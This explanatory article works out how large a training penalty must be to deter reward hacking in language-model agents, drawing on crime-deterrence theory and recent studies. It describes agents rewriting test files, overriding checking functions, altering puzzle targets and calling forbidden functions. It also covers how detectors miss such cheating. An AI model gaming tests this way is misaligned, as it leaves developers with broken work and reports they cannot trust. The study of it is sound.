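# How large a penalty must be to stop a learning agent from cheating

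## Training by reward, cheating, and what it means to stop

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use it to teach language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to solve mathematical problems, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that takes actions, such as running commands and editing files, is called an agent. The score stands in for what the developers want, and an agent can sometimes earn it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

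Trainers often respond to cheating by subtracting a penalty from the score of any attempt they catch. A common rule of thumb is that the penalty must exceed the reward from cheating. The rule is appealing because a thief still profits if the fine is smaller than the loot. But training doesn't affect an agent the way a fine affects a thief, and this difference changes how large the penalty must be.

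### The training loop

Training changes the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities it uses to choose among possible actions or answers. The agent attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses by probability. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times, usually with a different task each time.

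An attempt's reward minus the average is its advantage (some algorithms take the average only over attempts at the same task, and some rescale the result). In the simplest case the policy holds a numerical weight for each action, a higher weight meaning a higher probability, and one update changes the weight of action a, on average, in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the present probability of the action, r(a) its reward and r̄ the average reward under the present policy. A reward of 0.6 therefore encourages an action when the average is 0.4 and discourages it when the average is 0.8. And an action that the agent never tries has a probability of zero in practice, so neither reward nor penalty touches it directly.

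The agent needs no foresight for any of this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes early learning systems that found high-scoring tricks more or less by accident and kept them because they scored well. It also recounts OpenAI's explanation of why its own models often mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company had built a grading model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned such creatures happened to score higher. The models picked up the habit without anyone asking for it and without having to plan it.

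A penalty enters the loop as a lower reward. The updates respond only to penalties that attempts in training actually received, whereas a thief may fear a fine he has only heard of. Present-day models can reason about graders and rules. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models cheated while showing awareness that users did not want it. But the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Whether or not an agent has thought about punishment, the update compares its reward with the average.

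### Cheating in a coding task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that converts times between time zones, and supplies a file of twelve tests. The grader runs the tests and gives a reward R, here 1, to any attempt that passes all twelve. An honest attempt that fails still receives a floor reward f, here 0.1, for code that at least runs. This agent's honest success rate q, the probability that an honest attempt passes, is one third.

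The agent can edit the test file, which sits in the same folder as the function. In one attempt, the agent replaces the twelve tests with twelve that always pass, leaves the function broken, and receives R. This is cheating, which means obtaining the training reward without doing the task as intended. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which an agent can cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into its code.

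*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of this kind are narrow, because they check the final result and ignore how the agent reached it. They still have a reputation for being hard to fool, since a program runs them without relying on human taste. The paper describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that raise the measured reward while lowering the true reward, which the developers had in mind but could not write down. A stricter formal definition requires that training on the measured reward lower the expected true reward. Neither definition assumes that the agent intends to deceive. AISI likewise uses "cheating" for actions outside the scope or rules of a task, without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

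Suppose the agent attempts the repair ten times. It works honestly in nine attempts, passing three times and failing six, and rewrites the tests in the other. The table gives the advantage of each kind of attempt, first with no penalty and then with a penalty P of 0.4 on the cheating attempt.

| Attempt | Number | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, P = 0.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
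| Honest, tests fail | 6 | 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.1 | −0.32 |
| Honest, tests pass | 3 | 1 | +0.54 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Rewrites the tests | 1 | 1 | +0.54 | 0.6 | +0.18 |

Without a penalty, the average reward is 0.46, and the update encourages rewriting the tests exactly as much as an honest success, because the grader gave both the same reward. Most honest attempts fail, so the average advantage of the nine honest attempts is −0.06, and training moves the agent away from honest work overall even though it encourages the honest successes. The penalty of 0.4 lowers the cheating attempt's reward to 0.6, but it also lowers the average to 0.42. The cheating attempt is still above average, so the agent will learn to cheat more often.

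The discussion so far has assumed that every cheating attempt is penalized, but in practice the penalty applies only when a detector flags an attempt. A detector may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model reviewing the agent's work. Gabor and colleagues tried additional tests that the agent could not see, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. A detector's detection rate d is the share of cheating attempts that it flags, and its false-positive rate e is the share of honest attempts that it flags.

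For the time-zone task, a check for edits would catch the rewritten tests. It would also flag an agent that found a mistake in one of the twelve tests, corrected it and told the developer. That is honest work, so flagging it counts towards e. AISI faced both false positives and missed cheating when it built a language-model monitor. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and still presented their counts as lower bounds. A detector can also miss cheating entirely. By Rogero's account, OpenAI's models spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting one of the company's internal software systems, and the company learned of it only when the system crashed. A penalty of any size would have had no effect during those months, because nothing had been detected to trigger it.

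The line between honest work and cheating can be unclear, and then d and e have no fixed values. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, treats the same act differently depending on the setting. Reading an existing proof is fine when answering an ordinary request, but it is cheating in an interview meant to test the agent's own ability. The benchmark also permits the agent to come across a clue to the answer, but not to follow it. The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of its ability, and it used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After he added a definition of "your own ability", it used one in none of 5 attempts. Five attempts are few, but a trainer who had penalised the first 20 would have been punishing, at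 least in part, how the model interpreted the instructions.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Leading models still cheat, at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end with 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the same results. Rates also vary considerably between tests. Phan and colleagues, who plant temptations in difficult tasks, measured 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, while Fakti.bg reports 4.1% and 50.9% for the same models on Gray Swan's test.

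### Four meanings of "stops cheating"

Stopping an agent from cheating can mean any of four things, and a penalty large enough for one can be too small for another.

The claim may concern the best available policy, meaning the one with the highest expected reward among those the agent could learn. In the time-zone task, with P at 0.4 and a detector that catches every rewritten test and makes no false accusations, cheating earns 0.6. Suppose that with practice the agent could raise its honest success rate from one third to nine tenths. Honest work would then earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on average, so the best policy would not cheat, and in this sense a penalty of 0.4 is enough.

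Stopping cheating can also mean that the next update makes it rarer, and the same penalty fails to do this. The agent currently succeeds honestly only a third of the time, so rewriting the tests still scores above its average, and the update makes rewriting more common. Further practice may not correct this, because as cheating spreads, the agent makes fewer honest attempts and gets less of the practice that would have raised q. It can settle into cheating even though it could have learned a better honest policy. An update can also make rewritten tests rarer even though the best policy is a subtler trick that the agent has yet to try.

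Developers with a model to release are more likely to care about a third matter, whether the cheating rate falls below a stated level within a finite training run. This depends on the speed of the updates as well as their direction. Under the simple rule given above, the number of updates needed is roughly inversely proportional to the margin by which cheating earns less than honest work. A penalty that leaves a margin of 0.01 needs about twenty times as many updates as one that leaves 0.2, and the run may end first. Algorithms that rescale rewards change this calculation. Rare cheating is also slow to remove because most batches contain none to penalise. If the model cheats in one attempt in a thousand, about ninety-nine in a hundred batches of ten attempts contain no cheating. Rogero cites work by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models in which monitoring and penalising particular patterns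 of cheating reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

A stated level must also be measurable. Gray Swan's test repeats each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A developer that had promised a rate below 5% could not tell from that result whether it had kept the promise.

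The most demanding claim is that the agent does not cheat on new tasks, where no detector is running and no penalty applies. The size of P can matter there only through what the agent has already learned, and an agent that has learned to leave test files alone may have learned little about anything else. In the results of Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol looked for the existing fix in 0% of software-engineering tasks, but its cheating rate was 100% in each of creative writing, tedious computation and office work. Those figures don't show whether penalties in training produced the gap, but they do show that a model with a clean record in coding may still cheat at other work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a closer parallel, an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat in programming and picked up other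 bad behaviour. Further training on human feedback made the model appear well behaved in conversation, but it continued to misbehave in programming.

How readily a habit carries over to new tasks may also depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that a tendency to cheat on some coding problems spread to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. The experiment did not test whether honest habits also carry over more readily in some models than in others. If they do, a penalty large enough to stop one model cheating on new tasks could fail for another, even with the same reward values.

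Under the rule of thumb, the trainer in the time-zone task would set P above 1, the full reward from cheating. The questions are whether P should be compared with R at all, and how large P must be for each of the four claims to hold, given f, q, d and e.

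## The basic condition: the penalty against the extra gain from cheating

Start with the easiest case for the trainer: the detector flags every cheating attempt and no honest ones, and cheating always gets past the grader. A cheating attempt then earns R − P every time. An honest attempt earns R with probability q and the floor reward f the rest of the time, so on average it earns

qR + (1 − q)f = f + q(R − f).

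Cheating earns less than honest work when

R − P < f + q(R − f),

which rearranges to

P > (1 − q)(R − f).

The right-hand side is the extra gain from cheating, which is the reward for successful, unpunished cheating minus the expected reward of honest work. A penalty larger than this gain is an offsetting penalty. R − f is the difference in reward between passing and failing, and 1 − q is the chance that an honest attempt fails. The two are multiplied because cheating raises the reward only when honest work would have failed.

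In the time-zone task the extra gain from cheating is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The penalty of 0.4 was 0.2 less than that, so the update still favoured rewriting the tests. A penalty above 0.6 would have made the update discourage cheating.

A training update compares each attempt with the average of all attempts, cheating ones included, whereas the condition compares cheating with honest work alone. When the agent has only these two behaviours, the comparisons agree. The average lies between the two expected rewards, so cheating falls below it exactly when cheating earns less than honest work. If cheating makes up a share c of the attempts, its advantage is

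(1 − c) × (R − P − [f + q(R − f)]),

which in the time-zone task, with one cheating attempt in ten, comes to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The share c changes the size of the advantage but never its sign. A penalty that is large enough when the agent cheats in 1% of attempts is therefore large enough at 90%, as long as q hasn't fallen in the meantime. The speed of the correction does depend on c. Under the simple update rule, the push against cheating is proportional to c(1 − c), so it is weak when almost every attempt cheats as well as when almost none does.

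With R at 1 and f at 0, the condition reduces to P > 1 − q.

| Honest success rate q | Expected honest reward | P must exceed | Reward from cheating if P = 0.5 | Does P = 0.5 offset the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.5 | Yes |

The rule of thumb is correct only in the first row, where honest work never succeeds and an honest failure earns nothing. Any honest success lowers the threshold, and so does any positive floor reward. With f at 0.1, even an agent that never succeeds honestly needs a penalty of only 0.9. Deducting points for honest failure raises the threshold because it makes cheating more attractive by comparison. If a trainer deducts half a point, f is −0.5, and an agent that never succeeds honestly needs a penalty above 1.5.

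The derivation assumed that cheating always works, but it often fails. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected programs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and labelled the ones that took shortcuts. On test problems where the model could edit the tests, it counted 2,478 shortcuts, of which only 333 earned a pass for code that failed a hidden set of tests. The others either failed or accompanied code that was correct anyway. If cheating gets past the grader with probability s, and the trainer penalises every attempt, the condition becomes P > (s − q)(R − f). No penalty is needed if cheating works less often than honest effort. But training reinforces the shortcuts that work, so s is likely to rise, and it is safer to set P as if s were 1.

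### Bentham's rules and the day-care fines

The idea of weighing a penalty against a gain comes from the theory of criminal punishment. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published thirteen rules for it in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The first is that the value of the punishment must be at least "sufficient to outweigh that of the profit of the offense". Bentham thought that people would commit the offence anyway if the punishment were smaller, and the state would have inflicted it for nothing. The fifth rule is that a punishment should be no larger than the other rules require. The seventh is that it must grow as it becomes less certain, which matters when a detector misses some cheating. The ninth is that the punishment of habitual offenders must also outweigh the profit of the similar offences they have probably got away with.

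The rule of thumb is Bentham's first rule with the whole reward counted as profit. That is fair for a thief, who can usually steal a purse without losing his wages. But when an agent in training uses an attempt to cheat, it gives up what honest work would have earned on that attempt, which is f + q(R − f) on average. Its profit from cheating is R minus this amount, or (1 − q)(R − f). With profit measured this way, Bentham's rule is the same as the condition above.

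Bentham also defended the assumption that offenders weigh costs and benefits, arguing that everyone calculates to some degree, even, he suspected, a madman. A trainer doesn't need to assume this about an agent, because the comparison between the penalty and the gain from cheating is built into the training update.

Fining people can increase the behaviour being fined, which the condition doesn't predict. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. They counted late parents for four weeks, then had six randomly selected centres charge 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, whenever a parent came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals in those six centres rose from an average of 8.0 a week to 16.4 while the fine applied, and averaged 18.7 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. In the four centres without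 a fine, the average went from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3. Detection was certain, because a teacher had to wait with the child. Under the condition above, a fine that is too small leaves lateness worthwhile but less attractive than before, so the condition alone can't explain the increase. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may have learned that a small fine was the worst that could happen to them, or may have begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy without guilt. They accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Other studies have found the usual deterrent effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues ran a survey version of the experiment, and respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine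 fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income.

Neither of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations has a counterpart in the learning agent's update itself, where a penalty too small to reverse the spread of cheating still slows it.

### One penalty for easy and hard problems

Trainers usually set one penalty for a whole collection of problems, but q differs from problem to problem. In the table above, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the reward for cheating to 0.5 in every row. Honest work earns more than that in the last row and less in the other two. The same penalty can therefore remove cheating on easy problems while leaving it more rewarding than honest work on hard ones.

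A penalty based on the average success rate can be too small. Suppose the agent solves half of the problems nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, so its average success rate is 0.5. With R at 1 and f at 0, a penalty of 0.6 would be enough if the agent could not tell the two kinds of problem apart and had to cheat on both or neither, because cheating would earn 0.4 and honest work would earn 0.5 on average. An agent that can tell them apart will learn to work honestly on the easy problems, where honest work earns 0.9, and to cheat on the hard ones, where honest work earns 0.1.

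An agent may also discover how hard a problem is by trying it. It can work honestly for a while and cheat only if it gets stuck, all within one attempt. If it always notices when it has failed, this policy earns

qR + (1 − q)(R − P)

on average, while an agent that accepts its failures earns qR + (1 − q)f. Cheating as a last resort is therefore the better policy whenever R − P is greater than f, and q has dropped out of the comparison. To make it the worse policy, the trainer needs P > R − f. In the time-zone task this means a penalty above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for an agent that decides at the outset whether to cheat. A higher honest success rate makes the last resort rarer, since the agent gets stuck less often, but doesn't make it any less profitable when it comes.

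Models do cheat in this way. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes an agent with access to a forbidden function that returns the expected solution. The agent fails repeatedly, concludes that it cannot succeed honestly, and calls the function. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that grew stronger as failures accumulated. Artificially strengthening this pattern in a Qwen model led to more cheating, while moderately weakening it kept the agent trying honest fixes for longer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that, in runs without a penalty, cheating took over every time on a hard set of programming problems but only 60% of the time on an easier set.

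Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. From the reward they subtracted a monitor's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a fixed weight, so the weight was the largest possible penalty. They then counted how many of the passing solutions to new problems involved cheating.

| Penalty weight | Share of passing solutions that cheated |
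|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2–3% |
| 10 | 1–5% |

These figures are for the monitor that Jiang and colleagues designed, and the ranges cover different versions of it and different training settings. The model was prompted to make the tests pass by any means necessary, which helps explain why cheating was so common without a penalty. The comparison between weights is more informative than the rates. In the runs with strong penalties, about three attempts in ten passed honestly. If q was near 0.3, the average extra gain was about 0.7, so a weight of 0.5 was too small and a weight of 1 could be large enough on the average problem. On a problem that the model never solved, however, even a weight of 1 could at best make cheating score the same as honest failure. Jiang and colleagues also note that at a weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut can still rank above an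 honest failure.

One result fits less well. With continued training at a weight of 1, the average share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell to zero across six runs. If the model had been choosing separately on each problem, it should still have cheated on some of the problems it couldn't solve. Perhaps the habit of leaving the tests alone carried over from problems where honest work earned more reward. The quality of the monitor also mattered. In matching runs with another monitor, about half of the passing solutions still relied on cheating.

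### Penalties smaller than the reward in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a setting much closer to the derivation's assumptions. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and a second file with the function that checks the answer. It returns both files, with any changes it has made, and receives a reward of 1 if the check passes.

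In one puzzle the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters tried several combinations without success, then rewrote the checking function to accept any answer. A smaller Qwen model left the function alone and changed the target to 175, a number it had reached. The puzzle does have an honest solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but q depends on whether the particular model can find one.

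Detection in this task is exact, because the researchers kept the original numbers and target and counted an attempt as cheating if the check passed but the answer did not solve the original puzzle. The penalty therefore fell on every successful cheat and on no honest solution (in the notation of detection rates, d is 1 and e is 0). Every successful cheat also changes something in the files that an honest solver would leave alone, so a trainer could detect cheating by comparing the files with the originals, without verifying the arithmetic.

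Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had proved most prone to cheating. They first trained it to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to cheat, and then trained it by reward on 4,000 new puzzles. Without a penalty, cheating rose from almost none to 96% of attempts. They then repeated the training with penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so that a cheating attempt received a reward of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger ones reduced it more. The share of puzzles that the model solved honestly recovered and kept rising.

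Under the rule of thumb all three penalties should have failed, since even the largest left a cheating attempt with a positive reward. They worked because an honest attempt usually earned more. With R at 1 and f at 0, a penalty of 0.75 is large enough once the model solves more than a quarter of the puzzles, a penalty of 0.50 once it solves more than half, and a penalty of 0.25 once it solves more than three quarters. (The model could also earn a small reward for correct formatting, but honest and cheating answers could both earn it, so it cancels out.)

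A separate run suggests how high q could go. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the imitation data and repeated the training by reward. The model then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. At that success rate, the extra gain from cheating is 0.22, which is below the three penalties by 0.03, 0.28 and 0.53. A larger margin generally means faster suppression, so it isn't surprising that the larger penalties did better.

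The smallest penalty, 0.25, is large enough only when the model's honest success rate is above 75%. The model reached 78% after training without a cheating habit, but its success rate was probably lower earlier on. If it was below 75%, the updates at first favoured cheating on average. Two things may explain why the penalty still worked. The model started with almost no cheating, so nearly all of its early attempts gave it practice at honest work, and its success rate could pass 75% before cheating had spread far. It was also learning from many puzzles at once, some much easier than average, and on those the penalty was large enough from the start. A model that had started with a strong cheating habit, or with little ability at arithmetic, might have needed a larger penalty.

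The cheating that remained should have been concentrated on puzzles that the model couldn't solve. This is an inference, because Khalifa and colleagues don't break down the cheating rate by difficulty. On a puzzle that the model never solves, honest work earns 0, so cheating earns more under all three penalties. The differences between the penalties should come from puzzles of medium difficulty. If the model solves a puzzle half the time, cheating earns less than honest work under a penalty of 0.75 but more under a penalty of 0.25.

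The way the habit began gives some support for this. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution, so the examples that the Qwen model imitated showed cheating as a last resort. The numbers also roughly fit. A model that solved 78% of the puzzles and cheated whenever it got stuck would cheat in 22% of its attempts, only slightly above the 20% that the penalised runs stayed under. But the remaining cheating could also mean that training was slowly removing the habit from every kind of puzzle and had not finished. To distinguish these explanations, one could measure how often the model solves each puzzle with the checking function locked, and compare this with how often it cheats on the same puzzle when the function is open.

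## Imperfect detection and false accusations

Real detectors miss some cheating and flag some honest work. With detection rate d and false-positive rate e, a cheating attempt that gets past the grader earns R − dP on average. Honest work earns f + q(R − f) − eP, because some honest attempts lose the penalty too. Cheating earns less than honest work when

(d − e)P > (1 − q)(R − f).

The right-hand side is still the extra gain from cheating. On the left, the penalty is scaled by how much more often it falls on cheating than on honest work.

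Suppose R is 1, f is 0, and the detector flags 80% of cheating attempts and 5% of honest ones, so d − e is 0.75. If the agent's honest success rate is 0.4, the extra gain from cheating is 0.6 and the penalty must exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. If its honest success rate is only 0.05, the penalty must exceed 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27. A penalty equal to the reward is then too small, because cheating earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, while honest work earns 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. With this detector, a penalty equal to the reward is large enough only when the honest success rate q is above 0.25. The penalty given by the rule of thumb can therefore be too small when detection is poor, although it is larger than necessary when detection is perfect.

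| Detection rate d | False-positive rate e | P must exceed, if q = 0.4 | P must exceed, if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

The thresholds are higher still for an agent that cheats only when honest work has failed. If the detector flags honest failures as often as other honest work, the penalty must exceed (R − f) ÷ (d − e), whatever the value of q. In the example, this threshold is 1.33.

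When d equals e, the penalty lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. When d is below e, a larger penalty makes cheating more attractive. Wong and colleagues may have run into this problem in a non-coding task. They rewarded Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same series as Qwen3-8B, for writing detailed biographies, and it learned to invent facts. Their detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At its more sensitive setting, it flagged 68% of the invented biographies in a test set and 32% of the others. It then caught only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during training. If it was still flagging 32% of honest biographies, no penalty based on it could have favoured honest work.

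A detector's accuracy, the share of all attempts that it classifies correctly, doesn't determine d − e. If an agent cheats on 1% of attempts, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but it never triggers the penalty.

### Large fines and rare detection

If e is zero, only the product dP matters, and a trainer could make up for weak detection with a larger penalty. Bentham's seventh rule recommends something similar for criminal punishment, and the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning its average value to that person, exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. For an offence that brings in an income Y, with a probability p of conviction and a fine F, the expected utility is

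pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U gives the value that the offender places on each amount of money. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pF, which has the same form as R − dP. The alternative use of his time plays the part of honest work.

A fine of 1,000 dollars with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters a risk-neutral person exactly as much as a certain fine of 100 dollars. Becker showed that, because police and courts cost money, society's losses would be smallest if it lowered the probability of conviction almost to zero and raised the fine to compensate. The argument is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since a rare, large fine deters them more than a certain, small one. It fails for offenders who like risk. Becker thought that actual offenders probably did, because early statistical studies of serious crime in the United States had found that the probability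 of punishment had more effect than its size.

Later research on crime has mostly found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certainty deters, and little evidence that harsher punishment adds much. In *Deterrence*, Nagin later narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught, as distinct from the certainty of being punished once caught. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), severity does so little partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes.

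That reason doesn't apply to an agent in training, which needs no advance information about the penalty. The simple update rule is also risk-neutral, because it responds to average rewards. In theory, then, Becker's approach of punishing less often but more severely should suit learning agents better than it suits people.

A finite training run may contain too few penalties to deter cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in one attempt in a hundred, the trainer uses batches of 256 attempts, and the detector catches one cheat in a hundred. A penalty arrives about once every 39 batches, and about a hundred cheating attempts earn the full reward for each one penalized. Cheating may spread widely before the first penalty arrives. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, also weakens a very large, rare penalty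 through rescaling.

False positives also make it harder to compensate for a lower detection rate with a larger penalty. In the example with q at 0.4 and e at 0.05, halving the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.4 more than doubles the penalty needed, from 0.8 to 1.71. If detection falls to 0.06, the penalty must exceed 60, and honest attempts lose an average of 3 to false accusations, three times the reward for success. A trainer can reasonably rely on rarer but larger penalties only if the false accusation rate falls along with the detection rate.

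### One penalty with five detectors

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) kept the penalty fixed and varied the detector. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. A solution that passed the tests earned 3.0, and an answer in the right format earned 0.5, so R was 3.5 and f was 0.5. A function called run_tests checked each solution, but the model could replace it by writing its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned run_tests but not this loophole, and before training the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts. Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models cheated in 79% of their answers to new problems.

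The penalty was 3.0, equal to the reward for correctness, so a response caught cheating earned only the 0.5 for formatting. The researchers trained three models with each of five detectors, for 200 updates each. The first detector ran the original tests, so its verdicts were exact. The second and third reversed some of those verdicts at random, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating, and the fifth was a language-model judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

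Reversing 10% of the verdicts gives a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The other two detectors' rates can be estimated roughly from the reported figures. The probe classified 80% of attempts correctly during the penalised runs. Each of those runs contained at most three successful cheats, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false positives, which puts its false-positive rate at about 0.2. Its detection rate is hard to judge from so few cheats. The judge caught 85% to 95% of cheats but classified only about half of all attempts correctly, so it must have flagged at least half of the honest ones.

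The table compares the penalty of 3.0 with the penalty the condition requires. The model initially solved about 20% of the training problems. The higher success rate, 35%, is the average when cheating breaks out, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 paper.

| Detector | d | e | P must exceed, if q = 0.2 | P must exceed, if q = 0.35 | Cheating after training with P = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
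| Exact | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.95 | About 0% |
| 90% accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 15% on average, nearly all from one run |
| Probe | Unknown | About 0.2 | At least 3.0 | At least 2.4 | 0% |
| 70% accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | No run above 20% |
| Judge | About 0.9 | At least 0.5 | About 6 or more | About 4.9 or more | No run above 20% |

The results with the exact detector matched the condition's prediction. The 90% detector was at the break-even point when training began and should have become adequate as the model improved, but the only one of the fifteen penalised runs to end with more than 20% cheating used this detector. The results in the last two rows are surprising. The penalty was only about half to two thirds of what the condition requires, so cheating still increased the expected reward, yet it did not become widespread in any of those six runs.

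Less accurate detectors did more damage to the model's coding. Across the penalised runs, the correlation between a detector's accuracy during training and the share of problems the model could solve afterwards was 0.75. The judge, which wrongly penalised so much honest work, significantly reduced performance. With the exact detector, models solved more problems than models trained with no loophole, which surprised the researchers, who couldn't fully explain it.

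### The run that broke out

*Steering RL Training* describes the failed run with the 90% detector in detail. After about 50 updates, the detector happened to miss a few cheating attempts. Each of these earned the full 3.5, which lifted the average reward for cheating above the overall average, so the updates made cheating more common. By about update 100, the model was cheating in about 50 of every 256 attempts. With that many cheats, luck no longer made much difference, and cheating earned its expected reward of

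0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5 unless the detector flagged it. Cheating was still better than failing honestly, and it continued to spread.

The researchers suggested that a penalty of 4.0 would probably have prevented this. A caught cheat would then earn −0.5, so cheating would earn 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1 on average. They didn't test this penalty, and their calculation leaves out the honest failures that the detector wrongly flags. With those included, the penalty must exceed 3.0 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 on a problem that the model never solves, so 4.0 would still have been enough.

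In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues instead compared the 0.8 from cheating with the average of about 1.25 from an honest attempt, assuming a 35% success rate and deducting for false positives (0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0). By that comparison, a penalty of 3.0 was already large enough.

Both calculations are correct, because honest work was the better choice on an average problem but cheating was better on a problem the model couldn't solve. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so on a hard problem a cheating attempt is compared mainly with failed attempts. The same penalty and detector can therefore prevent cheating in one run but not in another, depending on when the first few undetected cheats appear and on which problems. If the detector misses one cheat in ten, there is about an 8% chance that it will miss at least two of the first five.

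### Testing the explanation for the quiet runs

The runs with the 70% detector are harder to explain. At the start of training, honest work earned only about 0.2 on average, because 30% of honest attempts lost 3.0. Cheating earned 1.4, and even a caught cheat earned 0.5, which was more than the honest average.

The initial rarity of cheating can't alone explain why it didn't spread before training ended. At 0.09%, a cheat or an attempted cheat turns up in only about one batch in four, but the runs without a penalty began at the same rate and all took up cheating within about 100 updates.

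The penalty could have slowed the spread of cheating enough to make the difference. Under the simple update rule, cheating spreads at a speed proportional to its margin over honest work. The 70% detector reduced that margin from 2.4 to 1.2 with q at 0.2, and from 1.95 to 0.75 with q at 0.35. Cheating should then have taken 2 to 2.6 times as long to spread as it did without a penalty, or roughly 160 to 260 updates, and the runs stopped at 200. The estimate is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but it shows that a penalty too small to stop cheating can still delay it until the end of a short run.

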